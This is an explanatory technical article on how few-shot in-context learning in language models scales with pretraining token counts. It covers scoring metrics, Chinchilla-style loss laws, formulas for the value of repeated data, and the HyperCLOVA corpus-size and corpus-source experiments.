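# How few-shot in-context learning scales with the number of pretraining tokens

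## What is few-shot in-context learning, and what does a pretraining token count measure?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from instructions or examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In a stage called pretraining, developers train the model, a neural network, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. They don't set translation or sentiment analysis as exercises at this stage, but a pretrained model can often do both when its prompt includes a few worked examples. This ability drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on more than two dozen datasets without fine-tuning it (retraining it on labelled examples of each task).

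GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens of text during pretraining, and some models released in 2026 processed about a hundred times as many. How much the extra text improves few-shot ability depends partly on what one counts as text and how one scores the ability.

### A prompt with and without demonstrations

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*, gave film reviews to HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart of GPT-3, to sort into positive and negative. A shortened English prompt in their layout, with made-up reviews and an added instruction, looks like this:

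```
Label each film review as positive or negative.

The jokes are stale and the plot drags. (negative)
I laughed all the way home. (positive)
Two hours of my life, gone. (negative)
A quiet film with a wonderful ending.
```

The text stops where the next label belongs, and the model's continuation is its answer. Each labelled line is a demonstration, so this is a 3-shot prompt. Shin and colleagues used 70 demonstrations for this task; Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. Without the demonstrations, the zero-shot version remains:

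```
Label each film review as positive or negative.

A quiet film with a wonderful ending.
```

The few-shot gain is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score on the same task. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% with no demonstrations and 41.5% with many, a gain of 27.1 points. On the harder half of ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 51.4% with no demonstrations and 51.5% with many, a gain of 0.1 points. The gain therefore doesn't measure how good a model is at a task. It can also shrink during pretraining because the zero-shot score rises faster than the few-shot score, so both scores are useful.

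Subtracting the zero-shot score from the few-shot score isolates the effect of the demonstrations only if the two prompts are otherwise identical, and in published pairs they often aren't. For translation, Brown and colleagues phrased the zero-shot prompt as a question, while their few-shot prompt joined each pair of sentences with an equals sign. GPT-3's gain of 18 points from French into English therefore includes any effect of the change in wording. Gains can also be negative. HyperCLOVA scored 7.43 from Korean into English with no demonstrations and 6.15 with four. Some published pairs are best not used. On KorQuAD, a Korean reading-comprehension set, Shin and colleagues report few-shot and zero-shot scores that are identical to two decimals for six of eight models, which looks more like one set of results printed twice than a true gain of zero.

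Even a cleanly measured gain does not establish how the demonstrations helped. They may have shown the model which familiar task to perform (task recognition), or they may have given it a new mapping from inputs to labels (task learning). Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that fit either explanation.

### Scoring the answers

In classification, the evaluator appends each permitted label to the prompt, reads the probability the model assigns to it, and takes the most probable label as the answer, so the model does not have to generate any text. If "(positive)" gets a probability of 0.030 and "(negative)" 0.012, the answer is positive, even though the model would most likely have continued with something else. Each additional token lowers an answer's total probability, so Brown and colleagues mostly compared the probability per token. For three multiple-choice datasets, they instead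 divided each answer's probability by its probability after "Answer:" alone, which removes the advantage of common phrases.

This method always produces a valid label, so a model that ignores the input still scores at chance, which is 50% with two equally common classes and about 33% with three. On Shin and colleagues' film reviews, giving the same label every time scores 50.35%. On YNAT, their set of news headlines with seven topics, doing this scores only 8.26, because the score is an F1 averaged over the topics, and six of the seven get zero. GPT-3's 49.4% on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is therefore no better than chance. An ability is called emergent if smaller or less trained models score near chance on tests of it and larger or longer-trained ones score well above chance. ANLI, a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, is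 an example of emergence with model size, since every GPT-3 model except the largest stayed at about 33%.

Free-form question answering has no such floor, so scores start from essentially zero. The model generates an answer, and the evaluator compares it with one or more reference answers. Exact match gives credit only for an identical string, usually after stripping capitals and punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference is "Chicago Bears" and the model writes "Chicago Bears football team". Exact match is 0. Two of the four words produced are right (precision 0.5) and both reference words are present (recall 1), so F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67. The HyperCLOVA model trained on the full corpus scored 56 on KorQuAD by exact match but 73 by F1. Evaluators score multiple-choice questions like classification, so chance is 25% with four options.

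For translation the usual score is BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences between the output and a human reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and BP is a penalty below 1 for output that is too short. With shares of 0.6, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15 and no penalty, BLEU is 0.308, or 30.8 on the usual 0-to-100 scale. Halving only the last share lowers it to 25.9. A model that gets single words right but never four in a row scores about zero, the same as a model that cannot translate. BLEU also depends on how the software splits text into words, so HyperCLOVA's scores of 23 into Korean and 6 into English don't necessarily mean that it translates into Korean four times as well.

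A point therefore means something different on each scale, and scores on every scale are noisy. Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation on ANLI's 1,500 hardest development questions at 1.2 points. Scores can vary much more with the choice of demonstrations. When Shin and colleagues drew new demonstrations for the headline task six times, one model's score had a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The standard deviation was 11.8 points for a nearly identical model trained without one miscellaneous part of the corpus. When scores vary this much, a difference of two or three points between two amounts of pretraining text is weak evidence of a real effect.

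### Counting tokens

"Training data size" can mean the number of tokens processed, the number of tokens processed per parameter, or the number of unique tokens. Shin and colleagues' experiment illustrates the difference well. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) for 72,000 steps each. Every step processed 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so each run processed about 150 billion tokens, or about 115 per parameter. One model made a single full pass (epoch) over a corpus of about 150 billion unique tokens, another made about three passes over 56 billion, and a third made about 25 passes over 6 billion. The three models had the same number of tokens processed and tokens per parameter, but their unique token counts differed by up to a factor of 25, and their few-shot scores also differed.

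A large training run can repeat some of its data and leave other data unused. GPT-3's corpus held about 499 billion tokens, but training used less than half of the filtered web pages and went over Wikipedia 3.4 times. The epoch counts that Brown and colleagues give imply that roughly 240 billion of the 300 billion tokens processed were not repeats.

The amount of text in a token also varies between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. The Korean-focused model Motif 3 processed 12.5 trillion tokens as counted by its own tokenizer, which can merge several words into one token. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the tokenizers used for comparison. Two models' token counts can therefore differ by 20% or more even if the models processed the same amount of text.

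*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) made tokens per parameter a standard figure. Its model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a ratio of 20. Earlier flagship models had ratios of 1 or 2. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 is the best ratio only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run use much higher ratios.

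Many recent open models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the weights. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) report both the total number of parameters and the number used for each token. The ratio of training tokens to parameters changes more than twentyfold depending on the count.

| Model | Parameters (active per token) | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter (per active parameter) |
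|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion (all) | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion (all) | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 16 (484) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion (13 billion) | 32 trillion | 113 (2,462) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 21 (673) |

*A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports about 8.2 trillion tokens, so not every 2026 model is at the top of this range. The model's data mixture deliberately over-represents some sources, so the number of unique tokens may well be lower.

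### Three ways to vary the amount of text

The cleanest design is to train a separate model on each amount of text and let every run finish, as Shin and colleagues did. The architecture, tokenizer and test prompts can all stay the same, but the number of unique tokens cannot change on its own. A smaller corpus must either be repeated to match the total tokens processed in other runs or, if every run makes one pass, provide fewer training steps. Random variation between training runs is also uncontrolled, since researchers can rarely afford to train each model twice. In their repeated trials, Shin and colleagues drew new demonstrations but kept the same trained model. Training even their 1.3-billion-parameter model took about 18 hours on a machine with 1,024 processors, which is why this kind of evidence comes mostly from small models.

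Checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, give dozens of data points from one run, but their learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, is a problem. Developers lower it gradually towards the planned end of training, and much of the final improvement depends on that. A checkpoint at 20 billion tokens in a run planned for 130 billion still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than that of a model whose whole schedule fitted 20 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues, who measured loss, think this effect partly explains why Kaplan and colleagues had advised using extra compute mostly for larger models. Few-shot scores presumably suffer in the same way, which would make a checkpoint curve start too low and exaggerate what the later tokens add. The mix of training text may also change during a run. The developers of Motif 3 adjusted it continuously, and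 those of A.X K2 blended in instruction-style data in the later stages. A late rise in few-shot scores in such a run could come from the new kind of text rather than the number of tokens.

Comparing released models covers by far the widest range of token counts, from GPT-3's 0.3 trillion to DeepSeek's 33 trillion, but controls the fewest other variables. Model size, architecture, tokenizer, filtering and languages all change together. Readers usually know the token count but too little else to correct for these differences. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the public documentation of 41 models or groups of variants against fixed criteria. Of these, 37 adequately disclosed the size of their data, three its composition by domain and two its composition by language. None met the criterion on overlap between training text and test questions, although some gave partial figures.

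DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on the exam benchmark MMLU, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. This is one of the cleanest comparisons of its kind, and it shows that Chinchilla's combination of model size and token count was the better use of that compute. Because both changed at once, it doesn't show how much the tokens alone contributed.

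### The loss law

To separate the contribution of tokens from that of parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 400 training runs. It predicts pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, in nats (units of natural logarithm). Perplexity, the other common measure, is its exponential. With N for parameters and D for tokens processed:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

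E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is never fully predictable. The terms with N and D are the extra loss from finite model size and finite training. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and processed 5 to 500 billion tokens without exhausting the corpus, so tokens processed and unique tokens are nearly the same in this formula.

The form of the equation has held up better than its original constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted them again. They got E = 1.817 (1.693 in the 2022 paper), A = 482 (406), a = 0.348 (0.339), B = 2,085 (411) and b = 0.366 (0.285). The original team confirmed that the values differed because its fitting program had stopped too early. The new constants imply that about 20 tokens per parameter is best, which matches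 how the team trained Chinchilla, whereas the old ones implied about 70.

Each doubling of D multiplies the data term by 2^(−b). With the 2022 exponent that is 0.82, a fall of 18%; with the re-estimate it is 0.78, a fall of 22%. The share is the same at every scale, but it is a share of less and less. This is the size of the term B/D^b, in nats:

| Tokens processed | 2022 constants | 2024 re-estimate |
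|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 100 billion | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 trillion | 0.16 | 0.085 |
| 10 trillion | 0.081 | 0.037 |

According to the re-estimate, going from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.10 nats, while going from 1 to 2 trillion lowers it by 0.019. For a model of Chinchilla's size and token count, the data term is about 4% of the total loss of 1.97.

The formula also explains the fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, and for a given amount of compute the loss is lowest where aA/N^a = bB/D^b. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that when a and b are nearly equal, the best D/N hardly changes with the amount of compute.

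*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) still calls this fitting approach widely used, but the fitted constants depend on the corpus. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues' own methods put the best model at 40 billion parameters on one web corpus and 73 billion on another. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the predictions also get worse the further one extrapolates in compute, which is a reason to distrust the bottom row of the table above. The law predicts loss, so getting a few-shot score from it takes a further step, which some researchers skip by fitting laws to accuracy directly.

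### Gain per doubling, and the choice of axis

For scores, the natural counterpart is the gain per doubling, which is the number of points a score rises each time the token count doubles. For scores S₁ and S₂ measured at D₁ and D₂ tokens, it is (S₂ − S₁) / log₂(D₂/D₁). For example, a score that rises 6 points between 50 and 400 billion tokens, which is three doublings, gains 2 points per doubling.

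Suppose a score is 40 after 10 billion pretraining tokens and rises 3 points with each doubling. It reaches 43 at 20 billion, 46 at 40 billion, 49 at 80 billion, 52 at 160 billion and 55 at 320 billion. On a linear axis, 12 of the 15 points gained are in the left half of the chart, up to 160 billion tokens. The curve rises steeply and then seems to level off, even though the gain per doubling is constant. The slope per token is 3/(D × ln 2), where D is the number of tokens, so it halves whenever D doubles. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes the same width, the same scores form a straight line. Real flattening is a fall in the gain per doubling, which only a logarithmic axis makes visible.

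A logarithmic axis obscures how much text each doubling adds. About seven doublings separate GPT-3 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the doubling from 16 to 32 trillion tokens alone takes more than fifty times the text that GPT-3 processed in total. Even on this axis, one shouldn't expect a straight line by default. The loss law bends because each doubling removes fewer nats than the one before. A classification score has a floor at chance and a ceiling at 100, so it can climb steadily only over some stretch in between.

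## What happened when one model was trained on smaller and different corpora?

Shin and colleagues ran an early direct test of how few-shot scores depend on the amount of pretraining text. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of HyperCLOVA on random samples of 6, 56 and 150 billion tokens, a range of 4.6 doublings of unique text, from a mostly Korean corpus of 562 billion tokens. They also trained models on single sources, such as blogs or news, and on combinations of these. Those runs were at least as informative as the ones that varied only the amount of text.

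### Three corpus sizes

The tests used the film reviews (NSMC), the news headlines (YNAT), KorQuAD, and Korean-English translation in both directions, with sentence pairs from the AI Hub collection. Prompts held 70 demonstrations for the two classification tasks and four for the others. Shin and colleagues averaged results over 12 random draws of demonstrations for the reviews, six for the headlines and three for translation. They could use only one set for KorQuAD because each passage comes with five questions, and four served as demonstrations while the fifth was the test question.

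| Unique tokens | Film reviews (accuracy) | Headlines (F1) | KorQuAD (exact match) | Korean to English (BLEU) | English to Korean (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 74.70 | 30.24 | 36.72 | 3.97 | 17.81 |
| 56 billion | 84.35 | 51.89 | 55.13 | 5.47 | 22.98 |
| 150 billion | 84.59 | 59.57 | 56.17 | 6.15 | 23.36 |

The step from 6 to 56 billion tokens is 3.2 doublings and the step from 56 to 150 billion is 1.4, so the gains are easier to compare per doubling:

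| Task | Gain from 6 to 56 billion (per doubling) | Gain from 56 to 150 billion (per doubling) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 9.7 (3.0) | 0.2 (0.2) |
| Headlines | 21.7 (6.7) | 7.7 (5.4) |
| KorQuAD | 18.4 (5.7) | 1.0 (0.7) |
| Korean to English | 1.5 (0.5) | 0.7 (0.5) |
| English to Korean | 5.2 (1.6) | 0.4 (0.3) |

Scores on film reviews, KorQuAD and translation into Korean level off whichever axis is used. The headline score and the score for translation into English seem to keep rising at nearly the same rate.

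The headline result is weak evidence of a real gain, because scores on this task vary so much with the demonstrations. A similar model, also trained on 150 billion tokens but without the miscellaneous part of the corpus, averaged only 50.76, below the 51.89 of the model trained on 56 billion. Even after averaging over six draws, the standard error is about 1.8 points for the original 150-billion-token model and 4.8 for the similar one, so a difference of 7.7 between two models could easily be chance. Translation into English varies less, with a standard deviation of 0.16 BLEU at 150 billion tokens, so its gain of 0.7 is probably more than noise from the demonstrations. But the translations only improved from very poor to slightly less poor, and the comparison uses one trained model per corpus size.

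Shin and colleagues describe the 56-billion-token corpus as a tenth of the original. This is true, but it makes the result sound stronger than it is, because the largest run used only 150 of the original's 562 billion tokens. Few-shot performance therefore stayed roughly flat across a cut of a little under two thirds.

They also compared 56 and 150 billion unique tokens in a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They published those results only as a chart, which shows no marked drop with the smaller corpus. This supports the flat part of the curve, but the chart gives no evidence about the steep part because it includes no model of that size trained on 6 billion tokens.

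### What repetition changes

All three runs in the first table processed about 150 billion tokens, which meant 2.7 passes over the 56-billion-token corpus and 25 over the smallest. Training on a smaller corpus therefore meant less varied text and more repetition. Because every run was about the same length, the results don't show that 56 billion tokens of training are enough for a model of this size.

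How much this matters depends on what a repeated token is worth. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* gives a formula for it, fitted to the final loss of 182 models trained on English web text. The idea is that each pass over a corpus is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before. A corpus of U unique tokens that is repeated R times after the first pass is then worth

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)ᴿU

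effective tokens, meaning the number of fresh tokens, seen once, that would give the same loss. With R* = (1 − δ)/δ, and as long as δ is small, this sum is close to

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

D′ is almost equal to the number of tokens processed when R is small, and it approaches a ceiling of U × (1 + R*) as R grows. The fitted R* is 15.39, so δ is about 0.06. Each pass therefore adds about 94% as much to D′ as the one before, and the ceiling is 16.4 times the size of the corpus.

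For the two smaller HyperCLOVA corpora, the formula gives:

```
56 billion unique tokens: R = 150/56 - 1 = 1.68
D' = 56 + 56 x 15.39 x (1 - e^(-1.68/15.39)) = 145 billion

6 billion unique tokens:  R = 150/6 - 1 = 24
D' = 6 + 6 x 15.39 x (1 - e^(-24/15.39)) = 79 billion
```

When the model was trained on the 56-billion-token corpus, the 94 billion repeated tokens helped about as much as 89 billion new ones would have. With the 6-billion-token corpus, the 144 billion repeated tokens helped about as much as 73 billion new ones. The last pass over that corpus helped only about a fifth as much as a pass over new text.

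By this measure the two larger corpora are almost the same size, at 145 and 150 billion effective tokens, a difference of 0.05 doublings. Their scores should be nearly equal, and on three of the five measures they were. The flat stretch therefore shows that, with training fixed at 150 billion tokens, a corpus of 56 billion unique tokens does almost as well as one of 150 billion. We can't tell from these three models whether scores would keep rising in a longer run. The formula also gives another reason to doubt the 7.7-point rise on headlines, since 3% more effective text shouldn't add that much.

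In the steep part of the curve, from 6 to 56 billion unique tokens, the effective count rises from 79 to 145 billion. That is 0.9 doublings, compared with 3.2 for unique tokens, yet KorQuAD gained 18.4 points. Either few-shot reading comprehension is very sensitive to the amount of text in this range, or the 25-fold repetition did more harm than the formula predicts.

### Few-shot scores under repetition in English

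The same English experiments offer a check because they included few-shot tests. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports average scores over 19 tasks, each tested with zero to five demonstrations, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. The models with 4.2 billion parameters all processed 84 billion tokens. Each average comes from five separately trained models, so a lucky or unlucky run affects it less than it would affect HyperCLOVA's results, which were not averaged this way.

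| Unique tokens | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 84 billion | 1 | 22.1 |
| 42 billion | 2 | 22.3 |
| 21 billion | 4 | 22.8 |
| 12 billion | 7 | 21.6 |
| 6 billion | 14 | 20.6 |
| 1.9 billion | 44 | 15.2 |

The average score does not fall with up to four passes. It is 1.5 points lower with 14, which is less than the 1.7-point spread around the single-pass average, and drops clearly only with 44. Models trained on OSCAR, a noisier web corpus, showed the same pattern, scoring 21.2 with one pass, 20.6 with four, 18.7 with 14 and 14.0 with 44. So the flat stretch in the Korean results is not specific to one language or one training run.

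The decline is much gentler than HyperCLOVA's, though, partly because of the choice of tasks. The average includes zero-shot scores, and for the models in the table, several of the 19 tasks, including ANLI and the synthetic reasoning set bAbI, stayed at or near zero however much unique text there was, so those scores could hardly fall. The OSCAR models did better on bAbI, and their score fell from 15.0 with one pass to 9.6 with 44. On SciQ, a set of science questions that the models in the table could answer, the score fell from 84.6 with one pass to 81.1 with 14 and 65.3 with 44. Even on SciQ, the relative loss at 14 passes was smaller than KorQuAD's drop of a third at 25.

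### How far to trust the formula

The published R* of 15.39 is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. When the same researchers fitted the token discount without a similar discount for parameters, they got an R* of 2.9. The parameter discount applies when a model is larger than its corpus can support. It counts HyperCLOVA's 1.3 billion parameters as about 1.05 billion with the 6-billion-token corpus and in full with the larger ones.

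Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found further disagreement in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. They trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on another English web corpus for up to 16 passes and got an R* of 7.75, while refitting the earlier team's own runs gave 38.7. They trace part of the problem to the underlying loss law, whose constants the earlier team had taken from runs by Hoffmann and colleagues. With those constants, the law explained only 71% of the variance in the earlier team's single-pass runs, compared with 99% after refitting the constants to those runs.

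The consequences for HyperCLOVA are very uneven:

| R* | Source of the estimate | Effective tokens, 56 billion unique | Effective tokens, 6 billion unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | Original runs, token discount only | 127 billion | 23 billion |
| 7.75 | Lovelace and colleagues' runs | 141 billion | 50 billion |
| 15.4 | Original runs, published fit | 145 billion | 79 billion |
| 38.7 | Original runs, refitted in 2026 | 148 billion | 113 billion |

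The 56-billion-token corpus is equivalent to nearly 150 billion tokens in every row except perhaps the first, so the interpretation of the flat stretch is reliable. The equivalent size of the 6-billion-token corpus is unresolved, with estimates that differ by a factor of five.

There is also a problem with the form of the formula. A repeated token can be worth little, but never less than nothing, so the predicted loss can level off but cannot rise. Real models do overfit: they memorize a small corpus and get worse at predicting other text. Lovelace and colleagues therefore count repeated tokens at full value and add a penalty. In its simplest version, with N parameters,

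L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with each repeat and with the number of parameters per unique token. This version of the formula explained 95% of the variance in loss among the multi-pass runs, compared with 58% for the effective-token formula. The researchers also trained models using the sizes and pass counts that each formula recommended for a given budget, and a more elaborate version of their formula led to the lowest perplexity.

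With their P of 0.023, repetition would have raised HyperCLOVA's loss by about 0.001 nats with 56 billion unique tokens and 0.12 nats with 6 billion. With the P they fitted to the earlier team's runs, 0.0029, the increase with 6 billion falls to 0.015 nats. The formula is better, but the effect of 25 passes is still uncertain.

A third group avoided fitted discounts altogether. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models on repeated text and compared each with measured single-pass runs of the same size. They could then read off how much fresh text would have given the same loss. Tokens in a second pass were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to one half after a number of passes that depends on the tokens processed per parameter, D/N:

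R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

HyperCLOVA's ratio of about 115 gives a limit of 8.4 passes. The 2.7 passes over the 56-billion-token corpus are well below this limit, and the 25 passes over the smallest corpus are far above it. About a quarter of the runs that repeated data and had a suitable comparison ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same unique tokens.

That probably didn't happen to HyperCLOVA. Shin and colleagues say that validation perplexity generally fell until the end of training, and the only exception they name is a model trained on 1.7 billion tokens of encyclopedias. The 25th pass over 6 billion tokens apparently still helped somewhat. One possible reason for the difference is weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small during training. Chai and Xiong didn't use it, and the models in their main grid had at most 361 million parameters. In Lovelace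 and colleagues' experiments, ten times the usual weight decay cut the penalty P by about 70%. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that their regularization method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text.

Other recent work supports the same conclusion. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) reports that leaving out an additive penalty made prediction errors 1.8 to 3.4 times as large, and that effective tokens were no substitute for it. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows, with proofs for linear regression and experiments on language models, that the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset. A single R* for every corpus is therefore at best an average. This is reassuring for the 56-billion-token corpus, which is larger than most corpora on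 which researchers have measured the effects of repetition.

All of these formulas predict loss, but repetition may harm few-shot ability more than the loss indicates. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) examined small transformers trained on text in which one part was repeated many times. The most harmful levels of repetition disproportionately damaged copying ability and induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Shin and colleagues repeated whole corpora instead of a part, so the finding doesn't transfer directly, but it is a plausible reason for KorQuAD scores to fall further than an effective token count would suggest.

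### Blog text alone

The random samples all have the same mixture of sources. Shin and colleagues also varied the amount of text within one source, blog posts from the Korean web portal Naver. Here are the three results, with the smallest mixed corpus for comparison:

| Corpus | Film reviews | Headlines | KorQuAD | Korean to English | English to Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, 150 billion | 83.50 | 60.68 | 50.74 | 3.82 | 20.11 |
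| Blog, 54 billion | 83.06 | 57.97 | 49.13 | 3.93 | 21.12 |
| Blog, 27 billion | 80.27 | 48.19 | 10.91 | 5.35 | 12.32 |
| Mixed, 6 billion | 74.70 | 30.24 | 36.72 | 3.97 | 17.81 |

Again there is little difference between 54 and 150 billion tokens, but the KorQuAD score jumps by 38 points when the corpus doubles from 27 to 54 billion. Taken alone, this jump could look like a threshold somewhere above 27 billion tokens at which reading comprehension emerges.

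The mixed corpora rule out a general threshold of that kind, since 6 billion mixed tokens were enough for a score of 36.72. Effective tokens don't explain the jump either. By the published formula, the 27-billion-token blog corpus provided 133 billion effective tokens in this run and the 54-billion-token blog corpus provided 145 billion, so the better model had 9% more. The mixed corpus provided 79 billion, yet the model trained on it scored more than three times as high on KorQuAD as the one trained on the smaller blog corpus.

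Which corpus gave better results depended on the task. The model trained on the mixed 6 billion tokens did better on KorQuAD and on translation into Korean, while the one trained on 27 billion tokens of blog text did better on film reviews, on headlines (by 18 points), and on translation into English, though that last score had a standard deviation of 1.95.

The jump comes from one trained model per corpus size and one set of KorQuAD prompts, and nobody knows how much the score would change if the 27-billion-token model were trained again. The perplexities do suggest that the model really got worse with less data. On a validation set covering seven sources, perplexity was 152.4 with 150 billion blog tokens, 155.7 with 54 billion and 165.6 with 27 billion. Going from 54 billion to 27 billion raised the loss by 0.06 nats, about twelve times what the effective-token formula predicts with its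 published constants. Those constants come from English text and another tokenizer, so they may not fit exactly, but the formula very likely underestimates the effect of halving the blog corpus. Even so, the skill nearly disappeared with only a small change in loss.

### Sources that fail and combinations that work

The largest differences in the study were between sources. Besides Blog, the single-source corpora were Cafe (posts from online communities), News, Comments (comment threads), KiN (a question-and-answer site), Modu (five public datasets, mainly news and other written Korean) and Ency (encyclopedias, including the Korean Wikipedia). Shin and colleagues counted few-shot learning as working on a task if the model scored above the midpoint between the score from always giving the most common label and the score of the model trained on all the corpora. This threshold was 67 for film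 reviews, 34 for headlines and 28 for KorQuAD.

In the table, an arrow points from the zero-shot score to the few-shot score. The table gives only the few-shot score for KorQuAD because the published zero-shot results are unreliable.

| Corpus | Unique tokens (billions) | Perplexity | Film reviews | Headlines | KorQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 150 | 120 | 61.7 → 84.6 | 42.8 → 59.6 | 56.2 |
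| Blog | 150 | 152 | 75.3 → 83.5 | 49.3 → 60.7 | 50.7 |
| Cafe | 82.5 | 171 | 69.4 → 57.8 | 38.1 → 11.0 | 3.1 |
| News | 73.1 | 235 | 55.0 → 50.7 | 48.0 → 14.4 | 0.1 |
| Comments | 40.7 | 225 | 57.7 → 79.8 | 32.5 → 36.2 | 14.7 |
| KiN | 27.0 | 188 | 65.4 → 54.7 | 36.1 → 9.2 | 4.9 |
| Modu | 5.9 | 226 | 72.5 → 69.9 | 35.3 → 43.3 | 30.2 |
| Ency | 1.7 | 549 | 43.0 → 53.8 | 30.2 → 28.0 | 0.7 |
| KiN + Ency | 28.7 | 165 | 56.8 → 59.2 | 37.7 → 42.8 | 42.1 |
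| Cafe + KiN | 109.5 | 142 | 59.3 → 76.4 | 45.4 → 57.0 | 38.5 |
| Cafe + News | 150 | 154 | 66.9 → 54.2 | 47.3 → 8.2 | 9.0 |
| News + KiN + Ency | 101.8 | 142 | 61.5 → 76.0 | 51.9 → 27.5 | 35.4 |
| Blog + Comments + Modu | 150 | 145 | 69.2 → 82.8 | 48.3 → 65.0 | 54.9 |

The models trained on Cafe and News fail on all three of these tasks, although these corpora are among the largest sources. The Modu model passes all three with less than a tenth of their text. Repetition can't explain the failures, because training went over Cafe and News only about twice, compared with about 25 times for Modu. Corpus size doesn't explain them either. With every large source cut to 27 billion tokens, the blog model still scored 80 on film reviews and 48 on headlines, while the Cafe model scored 50 and 9. Tripling the Cafe corpus from 27 to 82.5 billion tokens raised the model's KorQuAD score from 1.4 to 3.1.

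Without demonstrations, the News model scored an F1 of 48% on classifying headlines by topic, higher than the model trained on everything. With 70 demonstrations, its score fell 34 points to 14%. The Cafe and KiN models also lost around 27 points on headlines and more than 10 on film reviews when demonstrations were added. These models had learned enough about the topics to label headlines without demonstrations, so training on related text seems to help with the task itself but not necessarily with using demonstrations. Similarly, adding News to KiN and Ency raised the zero-shot headline score from 37.7 to 51.9 but lowered the few-shot score from 42.8 to 27.5.

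Fine-tuning supports this reading. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained models on labelled examples with LoRA, a method that learns a small set of additional weights. All of the models scored between 87 and 92 on film reviews and between 82 and 88 on headlines. The News model scored 86.6 on headlines, about the same as the model trained on everything, which scored 86.5. Few-shot scores had differed by up to 57 points, but after fine-tuning the largest gap was about 5. The choice of corpus affected whether a model could pick up the task from its prompt much more than how well it could learn the task through fine-tuning.

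Some combinations of corpora succeeded on tasks where each corpus alone had failed. On KorQuAD, the model trained on KiN scored 4.9 and the one trained on Ency scored 0.7, but a model trained on both scored 42.1, with Ency making up only 6% of the mixture. Familiarity with KorQuAD's passages, which come from the Korean Wikipedia, is not enough to explain the gain, because the Ency model had been trained on them too. Shin and colleagues suggest that predicting both encyclopedia articles and questions with answers gives the model practice at several tasks, and that reading comprehension draws on both. The pair's success was partial, since its score on film reviews, 59.2 with a standard deviation of 9.3, stayed close to chance, and KiN alone had already met the threshold in translation. Cafe and KiN are a clearer example, because each failed alone on film reviews, headlines and KorQuAD, while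 the model trained on both passed all three.

Combining sources does not always work, however. Cafe and News together supplied all 150 billion tokens without repetition, as much unique text as the full mixture had, but the model trained on them failed on film reviews, headlines and KorQuAD. The model trained on 6 billion tokens of the full mixture beat it by 21 points on film reviews, 22 on headlines and 28 on KorQuAD. That difference in sources had a larger effect than any difference in token counts in this study, however the tokens are counted.

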